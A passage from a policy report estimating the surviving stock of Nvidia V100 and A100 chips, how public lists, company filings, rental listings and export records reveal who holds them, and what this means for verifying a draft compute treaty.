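| V100, middle | 700,000 | 650,000 | 470,000 | 200,000 |
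| V100, high sales | 1,100,000 | 1,020,000 | 740,000 | 310,000 |
| A100, low sales | 1,000,000 | 950,000 | 780,000 | 460,000 |
| A100, middle | 1,500,000 | 1,430,000 | 1,170,000 | 690,000 |
| A100, high sales | 2,200,000 | 2,100,000 | 1,720,000 | 1,010,000 |

The full range of estimates is 110,000 to about 1 million surviving V100s and 460,000 to 2.1 million surviving A100s. For the A100, uncertainty about sales and uncertainty about losses each change the estimate by a factor of about two. For the V100, uncertainty about losses matters slightly more than uncertainty about sales, because losses have had longer to add up.

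The 30% rate in *GATE* would leave only about 270,000 A100s from the middle estimate and 43,000 V100s. The failure studies don't support a rate that high for either chip. Only very heavy scrapping would produce it, and continued demand for A100s makes that unlikely.

A fixed yearly rate is a simplification, since owners tend to keep nearly all their chips for five or six years and then retire many at once. Most A100s are younger than Summit was when it closed, Nvidia still supports them, and customers still rent them, so the table's middle rate of 5% a year seems a reasonable guess. That gives about 1.2 million still installed. The V100 has passed that age. Its largest machines have closed, Azure's service has ended, and its software is frozen, so losses have probably been heavier. At 10% a year, about 300,000 would remain. Both figures depend on judgments about how owners behave as well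 as on the failure studies.

The V100s and A100s together come to about 400,000 H100-equivalents. A100s account for more than 90% of that, so an error of even 200,000 in the number of V100s would change the total by only 3 to 6%.

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty also covers retired chips, so the 1% column is closer to the number governments would have to account for. That column exceeds the best guesses by about 350,000 V100s and 260,000 A100s, which probably left service without breaking. Sierra's shredded boards held about 17,000 of these chips, and Summit's V100s may make up another 28,000. The rest could be scrap, spare parts or complete servers in storage, and an owner who sent chips to a recycler years ago may have no record to prove it.

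## Public lists of machines: national laboratories and universities

Perhaps 1.2 million A100s and 300,000 V100s are still in service, and the easiest to find are in public supercomputers. Governments pay for these machines and invite scientists to apply for time on them, so the centers that run them usually publish the number and type of chips. Companies have less reason to publish these figures. Three public lists compile data on individual machines, but their creators wanted to rank computers or follow trends in AI rather than track old chips.

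### How the compilers work

Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026) publish TOP500, a ranking of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, every June and November. Owners enter voluntarily by submitting their machine's score on LINPACK, a standard test that involves solving a very large set of linear equations. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that cloud companies have little incentive to enter, because the test ties up machines and engineers that could be earning money. Chinese owners stopped submitting systems in 2022, presumably to avoid attention and American sanctions. A Chinese machine took first place in June 2026, but it runs on Chinese processors, and TOP500 reported no other big Chinese system in November.

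Small machines score too low to make the list. The lowest score in June 2026 was 2,660 trillion operations per second, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). Scores come from the LINPACK benchmark, which uses 64-bit numbers, and GPUs are much slower on these than on the 16-bit numbers common in AI. Most A100 machines on the list score 12 to 16 trillion operations per second per chip, so a machine needs roughly 170 to 220 A100s to qualify. A machine built with V100s needs at least 430.

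The ranking pages of TOP500 (2026) give the type of chip but not the number. They do give the total number of cores, or separate processing units, and Pilz and colleagues showed that one can work back from cores to chips. An A100 normally counts as 108 cores and a V100 as 80. Microsoft, for example, has four identical A100 machines on the list, all called Pioneer, with 157,440 cores each. Each server in them has eight A100s (864 cores) and two ordinary processors (96 cores), or 960 cores in all:

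- servers: 157,440 ÷ 960 = 164
- A100s: 164 × 8 = 1,312

The method gives the wrong count if the chips have an unusual number of cores. The Italian supercomputer Leonardo uses a special A100 that counts as 124 cores, and assuming the usual 108 would give about 15,700 chips instead of 13,824. The error would be noticeable because the number of servers would not come out whole. The method also counts only the chips used in the test, and the owner may have more in the same building.

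Pilz and colleagues built the second list, Epoch AI's GPU clusters dataset. They ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "A100 cluster", covering 2019 to early 2025 in 12-day steps. They used a language model to extract about 2,500 possible machines from more than 20,000 web pages, then checked these by hand. They also added machines listed in TOP500 and in papers on AI models. The dataset has about 500 systems that started up between 2019 and 2025, plus 225 earlier ones.

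A cluster qualifies for Epoch AI's dataset if, on the day it starts up, it has at least 1% of the computing power of the largest known cluster. In early 2019 the largest was Summit, so 276 V100s were enough. For clusters that started after 2024, Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) sets the minimum at the equivalent of 1,000 H100s, or about 3,200 A100s. If a state gathered 3,000 old A100s in one building today, the cluster would fall just short. A larger one might not appear either, since Epoch AI has deprecated the dataset and now refers readers to its database of frontier data centers.

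For systems in China, Epoch AI hides the names and rounds every number to one significant figure, so a published figure of 2,000 chips could mean 1,500 to 2,499. Epoch AI began doing this after hearing that Chinese owners had become less open once American think tanks drew attention to their machines. It may let trusted researchers see the full data. Pilz and colleagues also warn that some Chinese web pages cited in public reports later lost their information or began to carry malware. Inspectors who relied on open sources could likewise lose their evidence by publishing it.

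The public version of Epoch AI's list gives an owner for only 284 of its 482 records and a chip type for 283. About as many have a source link, so the same 200 or so records probably lack all three. Most of those records are probably Chinese.

The third list is the Compute Index, published alongside the annual *State of AI Report* by Air Street Press, the publishing arm of a venture capital firm. The report's *Compute Index Sources* gives the evidence for each entry as of October 1, 2026. The compilers count chips under the company or center that owns or operates them, and leave out machines they have no number for. Their A100 chart has only 11 entries, and there is no V100 chart.

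### The largest A100 machines

The 11 entries total 43,784 A100s. Meta's Research SuperCluster accounts for 16,000 and the Japanese technology group SoftBank for about 2,000. The other 25,784 are in public hands, and two machines, Leonardo and Perlmutter, contain 81% of those.

Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) listed a lower total of 41,208 in July. The difference of 2,576 is exactly the SoftBank entry plus 576 A100s in Alps, a Swiss supercomputer, so the compilers almost certainly added two machines they had missed. SoftBank's machine had been running since 2023. A rise in the total therefore doesn't mean that anyone installed more A100s.

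The index still omits many machines on the TOP500 list. It has none of the 16 A100 machines ranked between 101 and 200 on the June list, which hold about 17,600 chips by the core method. It also lacks Nvidia's Selene and the JUWELS Booster at the Jülich research center in Germany. Adding these 18 machines raises the total to about 69,600.

The table shows large A100 machines from the two lists. Pioneer's four sites are separate but identical machines, so they share a row.

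| Machine | Owner or operator | Country | A100s | Most recent listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research SuperCluster | Meta | United States | 16,000 | Compute Index, October 2026 |
| Leonardo | EuroHPC and CINECA | Italy | 13,824 | TOP500, June 2026 (No. 12) |
| Perlmutter | Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | United States | 7,168 | TOP500, June 2026 (No. 34) |
| Pioneer (four sites) | Microsoft | United States (three), Netherlands (one) | 5,248 | TOP500, June 2026 (Nos. 129–132) |
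| Selene | Nvidia | United States | 4,480 | TOP500, June 2026 (No. 45) |
| JUWELS Booster | Jülich research center | Germany | 3,744 | TOP500, June 2026 (No. 58) |
| Polaris | Argonne National Laboratory | United States | 2,240 | Compute Index, October 2026 |
| Pégaso | Petrobras | Brazil | 2,016 | TOP500, June 2026 (No. 117) |
| DGX SuperPOD | SoftBank | Japan | about 2,000 | Compute Index, October 2026 |
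| Chervonenkis | Yandex | Russia | 1,560 | TOP500, June 2026 (No. 101) |
| Titan | SK Telecom | South Korea | 1,240 | TOP500, June 2026 (No. 108) |

A machine can stay on the TOP500 list after it shuts down. TOP500 (2025) still ranked Sierra No. 23 in November, the month after it closed, though it was gone from the list by June 2026. Working machines can also drop off the list when faster ones enter. The June 2026 positions should still be a good guide, because only 27 new systems entered in November, the fewest ever.

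The evidence for continued operation is strongest for Leonardo. In June 2026 its operator, the Italian university consortium CINECA, inaugurated an extension with 1,328 H100s, which it is unlikely to have bought for a machine about to close. Perlmutter is closer to replacement. Its center is already installing a small early-access system for the successor, Doudna, so Perlmutter's 7,168 A100s could become available together within a few years. Argonne is planning two very large Blackwell machines, which makes Polaris a likely candidate for retirement too.

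The evidence is weakest for the largest machine, Meta's, with 16,000 A100s. The State of AI Report takes this figure from Meta's own blog. Meta has since built two clusters with 24,576 H100s each, and it could have moved, split up or sold the A100s without telling anyone. A company has no duty to correct an old blog post, and a treaty would have to replace this figure with a declaration from Meta.

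The lists are also unreliable on location. TOP500 puts one of Microsoft's Pioneer machines in the Netherlands, where the chips are. But it puts Nvidia's Cambridge-1, which has 640 A100s, in the United States, the owner's country, although Nvidia opened that machine in England in 2021. If the British government searched the list for chips on its territory, it would miss Cambridge-1.

A state that already hosts a machine like Leonardo would hardly need to gather chips. At half of peak speed, Leonardo's 13,824 A100s could perform 10²⁴ operations, the ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, in under six days. Italy hosts the machine in Bologna, where CINECA runs it, but it belongs to EuroHPC, a joint body of the European Union and participating countries. Inspectors could probably find it and get figures for its use easily, since a public center has to account for its machine time.

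### The V100 machines

Summit and Sierra dominated the public stock of V100s, and both have closed. The TOP500 list of June 2026 still includes three other sizable V100 machines, with these chip counts by the core method:

| Machine | Owner | Country | V100s | Place, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dammam-7 | Saudi Aramco | Saudi Arabia | 7,912 | 96 |
| PANGEA III | Total | France | 3,384 | 123 |
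| DGX SuperPOD | Nvidia | United States | 1,536 | 199 |

The three machines have 12,832 V100s, about 4% of the 300,000 that may remain and less than a third of what Summit and Sierra had. Two belong to oil companies, and none belongs to a laboratory or university. Oil companies were early buyers of V100s, which they use to turn seismic surveys into images of underground rock, work that doesn't need the latest AI chip. A third oil company, Italy's Eni, opened HPC5 in 2020 with 7,280 V100s. Eni has since added two much faster machines, HPC6 and HPC7, so HPC5 must be a candidate for retirement if Eni has not closed it already.

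V100 machines are also slipping down the ranking. Dammam-7 fell from 79th to 96th place between November 2025 and June 2026 without any change in its score. As the minimum score for the list rises, more of these machines will drop off while they still work, and researchers will lose the only regular public record of them. Smaller V100 clusters have little chance of appearing anywhere. A cluster of 250 chips is too small for TOP500, was too small for Epoch AI even in 2019, and has no chart in the Compute Index.

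### The usual size of a public cluster

Leonardo and Perlmutter are exceptional. Most public A100 machines on the lists have a few hundred chips, or between 40 and 100 eight-chip servers' worth:

| Machine | Operator | Country | A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeluXina | LuxProvide | Luxembourg | 800 |
| JURECA | Jülich research center | Germany | 756 |
| Berzelius | Linköping University | Sweden | 752 |
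| Alps (A100 part) | Swiss National Supercomputing Centre | Switzerland | 576 |
| Delta | University of Illinois | United States | 440 |
| Jean Zay | IDRIS | France | 416 |
| ASPIRE 2A | National Supercomputing Centre | Singapore | 352 |
| Gadi | National Computational Infrastructure | Australia | 16 |

Several of these are national machines that many universities share, so they are larger than what one university would normally have. A typical campus cluster probably has well under 200 A100s, since a larger one could enter TOP500 and universities like the publicity. But this is an inference from which universities are absent from the list, and some may not bother to run the test.

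Even these published counts are a little less reliable than they look. The index lists 440 A100s for Delta, while Cui and colleagues followed 448 in their failure study. The index's source for its Berzelius count is an earlier edition of the same index. Errors of this size don't matter to an estimate of the world's stock, but an inspector checking a declaration would have to explain a difference of eight chips, which is a whole server.

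Nearly all of these machines would need monitoring under the draft treaty, though Gadi's 16 A100s would fall just short of the threshold on their own. None is an obvious place to train a forbidden model, since hundreds of scientists would notice if they lost access. But 440 A100s running continuously at half of peak speed could reach 10²⁴ operations in only about five and a half months.

Chips are harder to trace after an upgrade. The University of Florida's HiPerGator AI opened in 2021 with 1,120 A100s. TOP500 now lists it under the same name with Nvidia's B200, a much newer chip, and doesn't show where the A100s went. They may be running in another university building, still public but no longer on any list. Other centers will have to decide what to do with their old chips over the next few years. A government that wanted old chips cheaply could ask its universities for them during upgrades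 and would not need to use compulsion.

### How much of the stock the lists cover

Pilz and colleagues gauged how much their search had missed by comparing the chips in their dataset with estimates of total chip production. They concluded that the dataset covered 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. For the A100, they found 234,000 chips out of an assumed 1.5 to 3 million produced, or 8 to 16%.

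The assumed output is a weak point. They base it on a report that Nvidia shipped 500,000 A100s in the third quarter of 2023, and on their own view that production peaked that year. That looks like Omdia's estimate for the H100, and Epoch AI's newer sales data have A100 sales peaking a year earlier. The sales ranges worked out earlier from Nvidia's accounts give a better comparison:

| Chip | In Epoch AI's dataset | Ever sold | Share covered | Share at the middle estimate |
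|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 203,000 | 0.4–1.1 million | 18–51% | 29% |
| A100 | 235,000 | 1.0–2.2 million | 11–24% | 16% |

The dataset seems to cover the V100 better than the A100, probably because public laboratories bought so many of the early chips. That advantage has shrunk as laboratories have retired machines. If the dataset's total includes the 45,000 V100s in Summit and Sierra, both now retired, at most 158,000 of the V100s it counts could still be working. Retirements affect the A100 count less, but it is already more than a year and a half old.

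Coverage varies much more by owner than by chip. Pilz and colleagues estimate that they found 43% of Meta's recent chips, 14 to 25% of Microsoft's, 5% of Google's and none of Apple's. They found only about 2% of the chips Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, including the A800. A company may announce its largest cluster to impress investors without mentioning its dozens of smaller ones. Public computing centers usually describe their whole machine on their websites.

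This bias affects their best-known result, that the private share of AI supercomputing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The public share fell from about 60% to 15%, and owners of mixed status hold the rest. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the shift. To illustrate how large the error could be, suppose the dataset includes 60% of the world's public computing power but only 10% of its private computing power, and that the computing power in the dataset is 15% public and 85% private. For every 15 public units in the dataset there would be 25 in the world, and for every 85 private units there would be 850. The true public share would be about 3%.

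The 80% figure also can't be applied directly to the older chips, because it covers all AI chips together, and H100s and similar chips made up most of the computing power by 2025. V100s provided over 90% of the computing power in the dataset between 2019 and 2021, so the 2019 split, when public owners held the larger share, better reflects who bought V100s. That split has the same bias toward public machines, and it is further out of date now that Summit and Sierra have closed.

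The publicly owned A100 machines in the index, together with JUWELS Booster, MeluXina and JURECA, have about 31,100 chips, or 2.6% of the 1.2 million that may still be installed. The lists could easily miss half of all public A100s, because so many university clusters are too small to be listed, and they might miss three-quarters. The public sector would then hold roughly 60,000 to 125,000 A100s, or 5 to 10% of the total. Intelligence agencies' unpublished holdings could push that higher.

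The TOP500 list gives a partial check. Its June edition has 62 public and private systems with chips of the A100's generation. The 20 largest or best documented have about 46,800 A100s, and if the other 42 average between 300 and 800 chips, the whole list has 60,000 to 80,000. Companies such as Microsoft, Nvidia and Yandex own more than a third of the chips in those 20 machines, so public institutions probably own no more than 50,000 of the chips on the list. Unless universities have far more unlisted chips than this suggests, companies own at least a million of the surviving A100s.

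## Company filings and rental catalogues: hyperscalers and GPU clouds

Five American hyperscalers (Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) probably own about half of all A100s. None publishes a full count. Their accounts give total spending on equipment, so outsiders have to work out the holdings from Nvidia's sales, analysts' estimates and the price lists of the four that rent chips to the public (all except Meta).

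### How Epoch AI divides Nvidia's sales

Epoch AI starts with what Nvidia tells investors about its biggest customers. Nvidia attributed about 45% of its data-center revenue to cloud service providers in the quarter ending July 2024, and about 50% to large cloud service providers in the quarter ending January 2025. Epoch AI takes both groups to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. In the quarter ending January 2026, Nvidia attributed slightly over 50% to its top five customers, which include Meta. Many of these sales pass through server makers such as Dell, and Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia counts them under the final customer.

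Epoch AI then uses analysts' estimates to divide the total among the companies. In January 2025 Bloomberg's analysts put Microsoft at 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, Meta at 9.3%, Amazon at 7.5% and Google's parent company at 5.6%. Omdia estimated that in 2024 Microsoft bought 485,000 chips, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000. Epoch AI puts the two sets of estimates on the same scale and takes rounded averages. It then divides by 0.88, because data centers brought in about 88% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024 and hyperscalers presumably buy few of its gaming chips, so Meta's 9.5% of all revenue becomes 11% of data-center revenue.

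Capital spending provides a check on the estimated shares, mainly for Microsoft and Meta, which buy most of their AI chips from Nvidia. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, the fraction of its capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen that year, which is implausible because Meta was rapidly building AI data centers. Epoch AI therefore raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%. The check works less well for Google and Amazon because both also design their own AI chips, and Amazon's capital spending includes warehouses.

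Hyperscalers also get slightly more chips for their money. If they make up half the market and pay 5 to 10% less than other customers, each dollar buys them 3 to 6% more chips than the average price implies.

The last column of the table is an original calculation that applies the 2024 shares to about 1.1 million A100s, the number that may still be installed, excluding the A800s made for China. It ignores the small discount.

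| Company | Share of Nvidia's data-center revenue, 2024 | Share, 2025 | A100s, if the 2024 share applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% | 230,000 |
| Meta | 11% | about 13% | 120,000 |
| Amazon | 8% | about 9% | 90,000 |
| Google | 8% | about 9% | 90,000 |
| Oracle | about 5% | 7–8% | 55,000 |
| All five | about 53% | over 55% | 585,000 |

Epoch AI has a higher estimate, more often cited in public discussion, that the five companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. That figure includes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, so it would be the wrong percentage to use for A100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) ranks Google first with about 5 million H100-equivalents, but almost 4 million of those are Google's own chips, and Google is well behind Microsoft in Nvidia chips.

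### Why the shares fit the A100 badly

The analysts estimated purchases in 2024, when Nvidia was selling mostly H100s and H200s. Epoch AI extends their shares back to 2023 with wider margins of error. Its ownership data begin in 2022, but coverage is weaker before 2023.

The sales estimates worked out earlier from Nvidia's accounts show how much this matters. Leaving out A800s, Nvidia sold its A100s in roughly these proportions:

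- May 2020 to January 2022: 600,000, or 40%
- the rest of 2022: 702,000, or 47%
- 2023: 193,000, or 13%

So even the extended shares properly cover only about an eighth of the A100s.

Nvidia's mix of customers changed a lot between 2020 and 2024. Public laboratories held a larger share of the world's AI computing power in the early years, and Oracle's rapid expansion in AI reportedly began only around 2024. Both facts suggest the five hyperscalers bought less than 53% of the A100s. But they also had fewer commercial rivals in the early years, which would have raised their share. CoreWeave, now the largest GPU cloud, had revenue of $16 million in 2022 and $1.9 billion in 2024, so GPU clouds can't have taken many chips from the hyperscalers in the years when the A100 sold best.

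Epoch AI assumes that hyperscalers bought the same mix of Nvidia chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China. This is fairly safe for 2024, when about 95% of the Nvidia AI chips in Epoch AI's estimates were of the H100's generation. It is less safe for 2021, when a cloud company could have spent much of its Nvidia budget on cheaper T4s. Its share of A100s would then have been smaller than its share of Nvidia's revenue.

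Capital spending can't settle the matter for those years either. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's share of Microsoft's and Meta's capital spending rose quickly during 2023 and reached 30% only in 2024. Before that, a large change in the number of A100s would hardly have affected the total. Oracle's capital spending doubled in 2022, but the increase was part of a general move into cloud computing.

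The shares also measure purchases, and a company may since have sold or scrapped the chips it bought. The first A100s were six years old in 2026, about the age at which the large cloud companies finish depreciating a server.

Half of the A100s still seems a reasonable starting estimate for the five companies together, but the true share could be anywhere from 35 to 65%, or about 400,000 to 700,000 chips. This range is a judgment, and the figures for single companies are even less certain, because an error in one company's share could be large even if the total were right.

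### Evidence from the A100 years

Announcements from the time would be better evidence, but there are few. In October 2022 Nvidia said that Oracle would add "tens of thousands" of A100s and H100s to its cloud. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that Oracle accounted for several percent of Nvidia's sales in 2023.

The statement's "tens of thousands" could mean anywhere from 20,000 to 90,000 GPUs, and Nvidia did not say how many would be A100s. If half were A100s, Oracle added 10,000 to 45,000 of them, or about 1 to 5% of the A100s that Nvidia sold in 2022 and 2023. The 5% share that Epoch AI gives Oracle for 2024 is at the top of that range. The announcement also described a plan, and Oracle could have switched part of the order to H100s as they became available.

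The public lists of machines add Meta's cluster of 16,000 A100s and Microsoft's four Pioneer machines, which have 5,248 in total. Together these come to about 21,000 chips, less than 4% of the 585,000 in the table. The rest may well exist, but a government could not find them from published announcements and would need the companies' own inventories.

### What a rental listing can show

Cloud companies and online marketplaces advertise chips by type and hourly price, and several websites collect the offers. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* covers more than 35 providers, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google, CoreWeave and Lambda. In September 2026 it still listed both chips for rent, with lowest hourly prices of $0.13 for an A100 module, $0.14 for an A100 card and about $0.05 for a V100.

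These are the lowest prices anywhere, and they can be far below what most customers pay. GPUTable's lowest price for an H100 module was about $0.16, whereas Epoch AI assumes $2 when it estimates CoreWeave's revenue. GPUTable's prices include spot rentals, which are cheap because the provider can take the chip back at short notice.

A single offer can also move the lowest price a long way. overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* collects prices once a day from two services, RunPod and Vast.ai. On November 14, 2026, the cheapest A100 card it listed cost $0.534 an hour, double the price a week earlier. The most likely explanation is that someone rented or withdrew the cheapest card. The same page had two offers of A800 cards, at about $0.47, although Nvidia sold around 121,000 A800s, so readers can infer almost nothing about the number of chips from the number of offers.

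Rental prices are more useful for judging which chips their owners will keep. Nvidia rates the server versions of the V100 and A100 at 300 and 400 watts. CoreWeave's H100s use about 2.1 times their rated power once the rest of the equipment is included. If the same ratio holds for the older chips and electricity costs $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, a V100 uses about $0.05 of electricity an hour and an A100 about $0.07. An owner renting out a V100 at the lowest price would barely cover the electricity, and would do better to switch the machine off or sell it. An A100 rented at $0.13 an hour would still bring in more than its electricity costs.

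At these prices, a state could afford to rent A100s for forbidden work. Running 1,000 A100s for 74 days, long enough to reach the ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, takes 1.8 million chip-hours and would cost less than $1 million at the November price. Finding 1,000 for rent in one building would be harder. Chips rented from different owners in different cities don't have the fast connections that ordinary large-scale training needs.

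If a cloud company lists A100s in a particular region, its name for an area with one or more data centers, it very probably has at least one working there. This can tell a government which companies to question. It doesn't reveal whether the company has eight chips or 80,000, and there are several other ways to misread a listing:

- The company offering a chip may not own it. Microsoft was CoreWeave's largest customer in 2024, with 62% of its revenue, according to CRN's *Seven Things To Know About CoreWeave’s S-1*. A chip that a customer rents from Microsoft could be in a CoreWeave data center, and an inspector who counted both companies' offers might count it twice.
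- An offer may be for only part of a chip.
- Chips already under contract don't appear as available. A cloud whose A100s are all busy can look the same as one that has scrapped them.
- Companies that use all their chips themselves have no listings. Meta, probably one of the largest holders, would be missing entirely.

An inspector could go further and rent every A100 on offer in a region. This would give a minimum count and perhaps some serial numbers. It would cost money, and cloud companies usually limit how many chips a new customer can rent. It would also miss any chips that other customers had already reserved.

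### CoreWeave's old chips

CoreWeave is the best-documented GPU cloud because it had to publish details of its business before selling shares in 2025. It began in 2017 as a cryptocurrency miner that used Nvidia graphics cards, and it later bought chips for AI. CRN gives its size at the end of each year:

| Year | GPUs | Data centers | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | more than 17,000 | 3 | 10 megawatts |
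| 2023 | 53,000 | 10 | 70 megawatts |
| 2024 | 250,000 | 32 | 360 megawatts |

CoreWeave did not say how many of the first 17,000 chips were A100s. Ten megawatts for 17,000 chips is about 588 watts each, including the rest of the equipment. Epoch AI concludes from this low figure that the fleet also included many weaker cards.

The power figure allows a rough guess at how many A100s CoreWeave had. An A100 would need about 840 watts by the ratio used above. If the other cards averaged 420 watts, CoreWeave had about 6,800 A100s, and if they averaged 588 watts, it had none. It must have had some, because it still rents them out, but one can't reasonably infer more than a few thousand.

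Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave retired about half of the 17,000 during 2023. The company never said so, but its figures offer a way to test the assumption. Epoch AI treats all the chips that CoreWeave added that year as H100s, and it calculates from the 2024 figures that an H100 with its share of other equipment uses 1,472 watts. The possibilities for 2023 are:

- no retirements: 36,000 new chips on 60 megawatts, or 1,667 watts each
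- half retired: 44,500 new chips on 65 megawatts, or 1,461 watts each
- all retired: 53,000 new chips on 70 megawatts, or 1,321 watts each

CoreWeave's power figures fit very well with half of the old chips having gone, but the company rounded those figures, so the fit is weaker evidence than it looks. If the true total for 2023 was 68 megawatts instead of 70, the best fit would be a third. If CoreWeave also bought A100s that year, which use less power than H100s, more than half of the old chips would have gone.

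Even if the assumption is right, CoreWeave may have retired less than half of its A100s, because the oldest graphics cards were the obvious ones to remove and A100s were still scarce and expensive in 2023. Epoch AI leaves the whole 2022 fleet out of its ownership estimates because those chips are now a negligible part of CoreWeave's computing power. That makes sense for a study of the AI industry, but it means the estimates include no A100s for CoreWeave, which certainly has some.

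On CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), chief financial officer Nitin Agrawal announced the A100 contract that runs into 2029. He called the price attractive but did not disclose it, the customer or the number of chips. He said that CoreWeave was largely sold out of older Nvidia chips and that only a very limited part of its fleet was coming up for renewal. The company had raised its prices by about 25% in July.

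Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, has similarly claimed that A100s sold six years ago are still fully used, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Both executives have reasons to present old chips as valuable. CoreWeave borrows heavily to buy chips, and its lenders would worry if the chips lost their value quickly. Agrawal's statements are still decent evidence about CoreWeave itself, since misleading investors about sales would expose the company to lawsuits. But they are weak evidence about the world's A100s, because CoreWeave's few thousand are well under 1% of the total.

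If other clouds are in the same position, a state would find few spare A100s to rent in large groups. The cheap offers on marketplaces are mostly for small numbers of chips, often on short terms.

Sold-out chips can still be idle. CoreWeave earned 96% of its 2024 revenue from contracts under which customers reserve capacity and pay for it whether or not they use it. A customer whose project ended early might leave its chips unused for months. It might be willing to give them up for a refund, but only it and CoreWeave would know they were idle. To find such chips, a government would have to ask for usage records, because sales records would list them as taken.

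### Who could redirect the chips

The company that operates a cloud has more practical control over its chips than anyone else. It uses software to set which customers can use which servers, so it can cut off one customer and admit another without moving any hardware. But it can't turn A100s in ten cities into one good training cluster. A hyperscaler with 200,000 A100s might have many usable groups of a few thousand chips and none much larger.

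An operator's contracts with customers are a bigger obstacle to freeing its chips than the technology. CoreWeave's committed contracts typically last two to five years. Its *2025 Annual Report* gives an average of five years, up from four a year earlier. Only 4% of its revenue in 2024 came from outside such contracts, so it could free few chips without breaking an agreement or paying a customer to leave. A company with more short rentals could stop accepting new customers and wait for existing rentals to end. Meta could reassign its chips even more easily, because it uses them mainly for its own work.

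Lenders are probably less of an obstacle for A100s than for newer chips. CoreWeave usually borrows to build a cluster for a particular contract, with the chips as security. Agrawal said that the customer's payments repay this debt during the first contract, after which CoreWeave can rent the cluster to anyone. An A100 on its second contract should therefore be free of such a loan. New H100s and Blackwell chips in the same building may still be security for loans, and a lender could object if a state took them. Smaller clouds may have borrowed on different terms.

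Landlords have narrower control. CoreWeave's *Prospectus* counts the data centers it leases, including parts of buildings, as its own. The owner of such a building can let officials in or turn off the power, but normally can't run a program on its tenant's machines. A state that wanted to use the chips where they are would still need CoreWeave's staff or someone with equivalent access.

### An American owner and a foreign building

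Ownership figures for hyperscalers and GPU clouds count chips by company. Nearly all the companies are American, but they have data centers in many other countries, so the figures don't show that more than half of the world's A100s are in the United States.

CoreWeave's older A100s are probably easier to locate than the spread of its data centers suggests. At the end of 2024 it had 28 data centers in the United States, two in Britain, one in Sweden and one in Spain, according to Futuriom's *CoreWeave IPO Filing Offers a Glimpse Inside* (2025). It had 43 by the end of 2025, and in 2026 it contracted for 360 megawatts of power in Indonesia. But it had only three at the end of 2022, so any A100s it owned then were probably in those three, and it would have had little reason to move them far.

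If CoreWeave had A100s in Sweden, the Swedish government could send officials to the building, but staff in the United States could lock the machines remotely before the officials arrived. The American government could order CoreWeave to stop serving a customer in Sweden, but its officials couldn't enter the building without Swedish consent. Either government could probably keep the chips from being used, but putting them to a new use would be much easier if the two cooperated. The same applies to the 1,312 A100s in Microsoft's Pioneer machine in the Netherlands.

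Nvidia's accounts don't show where its chips are installed. About 20% of its revenue in its latest fiscal year came from customers headquartered in Taiwan, many of which presumably assemble servers for others. Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-center revenue from these customers was for final customers based in the United States and Europe. That estimate still goes by the final customer's home country, and an American customer could install the servers in Malaysia or Brazil.

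A chip's user may be from a third country. Oracle rents AI chips to Chinese customers from data centers reportedly outside China, and Epoch AI names ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as one of those customers. Epoch AI's estimates count these chips as Oracle's, and a Chinese baseline declaration covering only chips in China would omit them. The Chinese government could press ByteDance to run a particular program on the chips, but it could not seize them, and Oracle could end the service at any time.

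## Export records, leaks and street prices: the chips in China

Chinese customers probably bought about a fifth of the A100s Nvidia sold, counting A800s. Most of those sales were legal, so Nvidia should have records of them. The evidence for chips that arrived illegally comes from court cases, journalists, customs statistics and traders' quoted prices.

### What Nvidia could legally sell

Until autumn 2022 Nvidia could sell both the V100 and the A100 to most Chinese customers. The US government then halted sales of the A100 and the new H100 (in September, according to The Next Platform). In October the Commerce Department issued a general rule covering advanced chips that reached limits on both computing speed and the speed of their links to other chips.

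Nvidia responded with the A800, which computes as fast as the A100 but has links of 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. It comes as two cards and one module and went into production in the third quarter of 2022, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new cut-down A800 GPU created because of US export controls*. The slower links reduce speed somewhat when many chips train one model together. The A800 still counts as 0.32 H100-equivalents, the same as an A100, because the unit doesn't account for link speed. In October 2023 the Commerce Department tightened its rule and ended legal sales of the A800 as well.

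The V100 was below both of the 2022 limits, with 40% of the A100's speed and links half as fast. The rule therefore didn't stop V100 sales, which had mostly ended by then because the A100 had replaced the V100. Chinese companies could probably still import used V100s legally, unless they were under separate US sanctions.

### The legal stock

Nvidia has not published its A100 sales to China. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese customers bought 10 to 20% of A100s before the controls. Nvidia sold roughly 600,000 A100s up to January 2022 (estimated earlier from its annual reports), and Epoch AI counts another 589,000 from February to September 2022. That would put Chinese purchases at about 120,000 to 240,000 chips, assuming that China's share was the same in 2020 and 2021 as in 2022. There is little evidence for this assumption.

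In 2022, Nvidia expected the new controls to cost it $400 million in a single quarter, according to The Next Platform. At $10,000 to $15,000 per chip, that would be 27,000 to 40,000 A100s, or 12 to 19% of the 215,000 that Epoch AI counts for July to September. This rough estimate falls within the 10 to 20% range, but it may not be an independent check, because Epoch AI also drew on Nvidia's statements about China and may have used this one. Some of the $400 million may also have been for networking equipment or whole servers, which would mean fewer chips.

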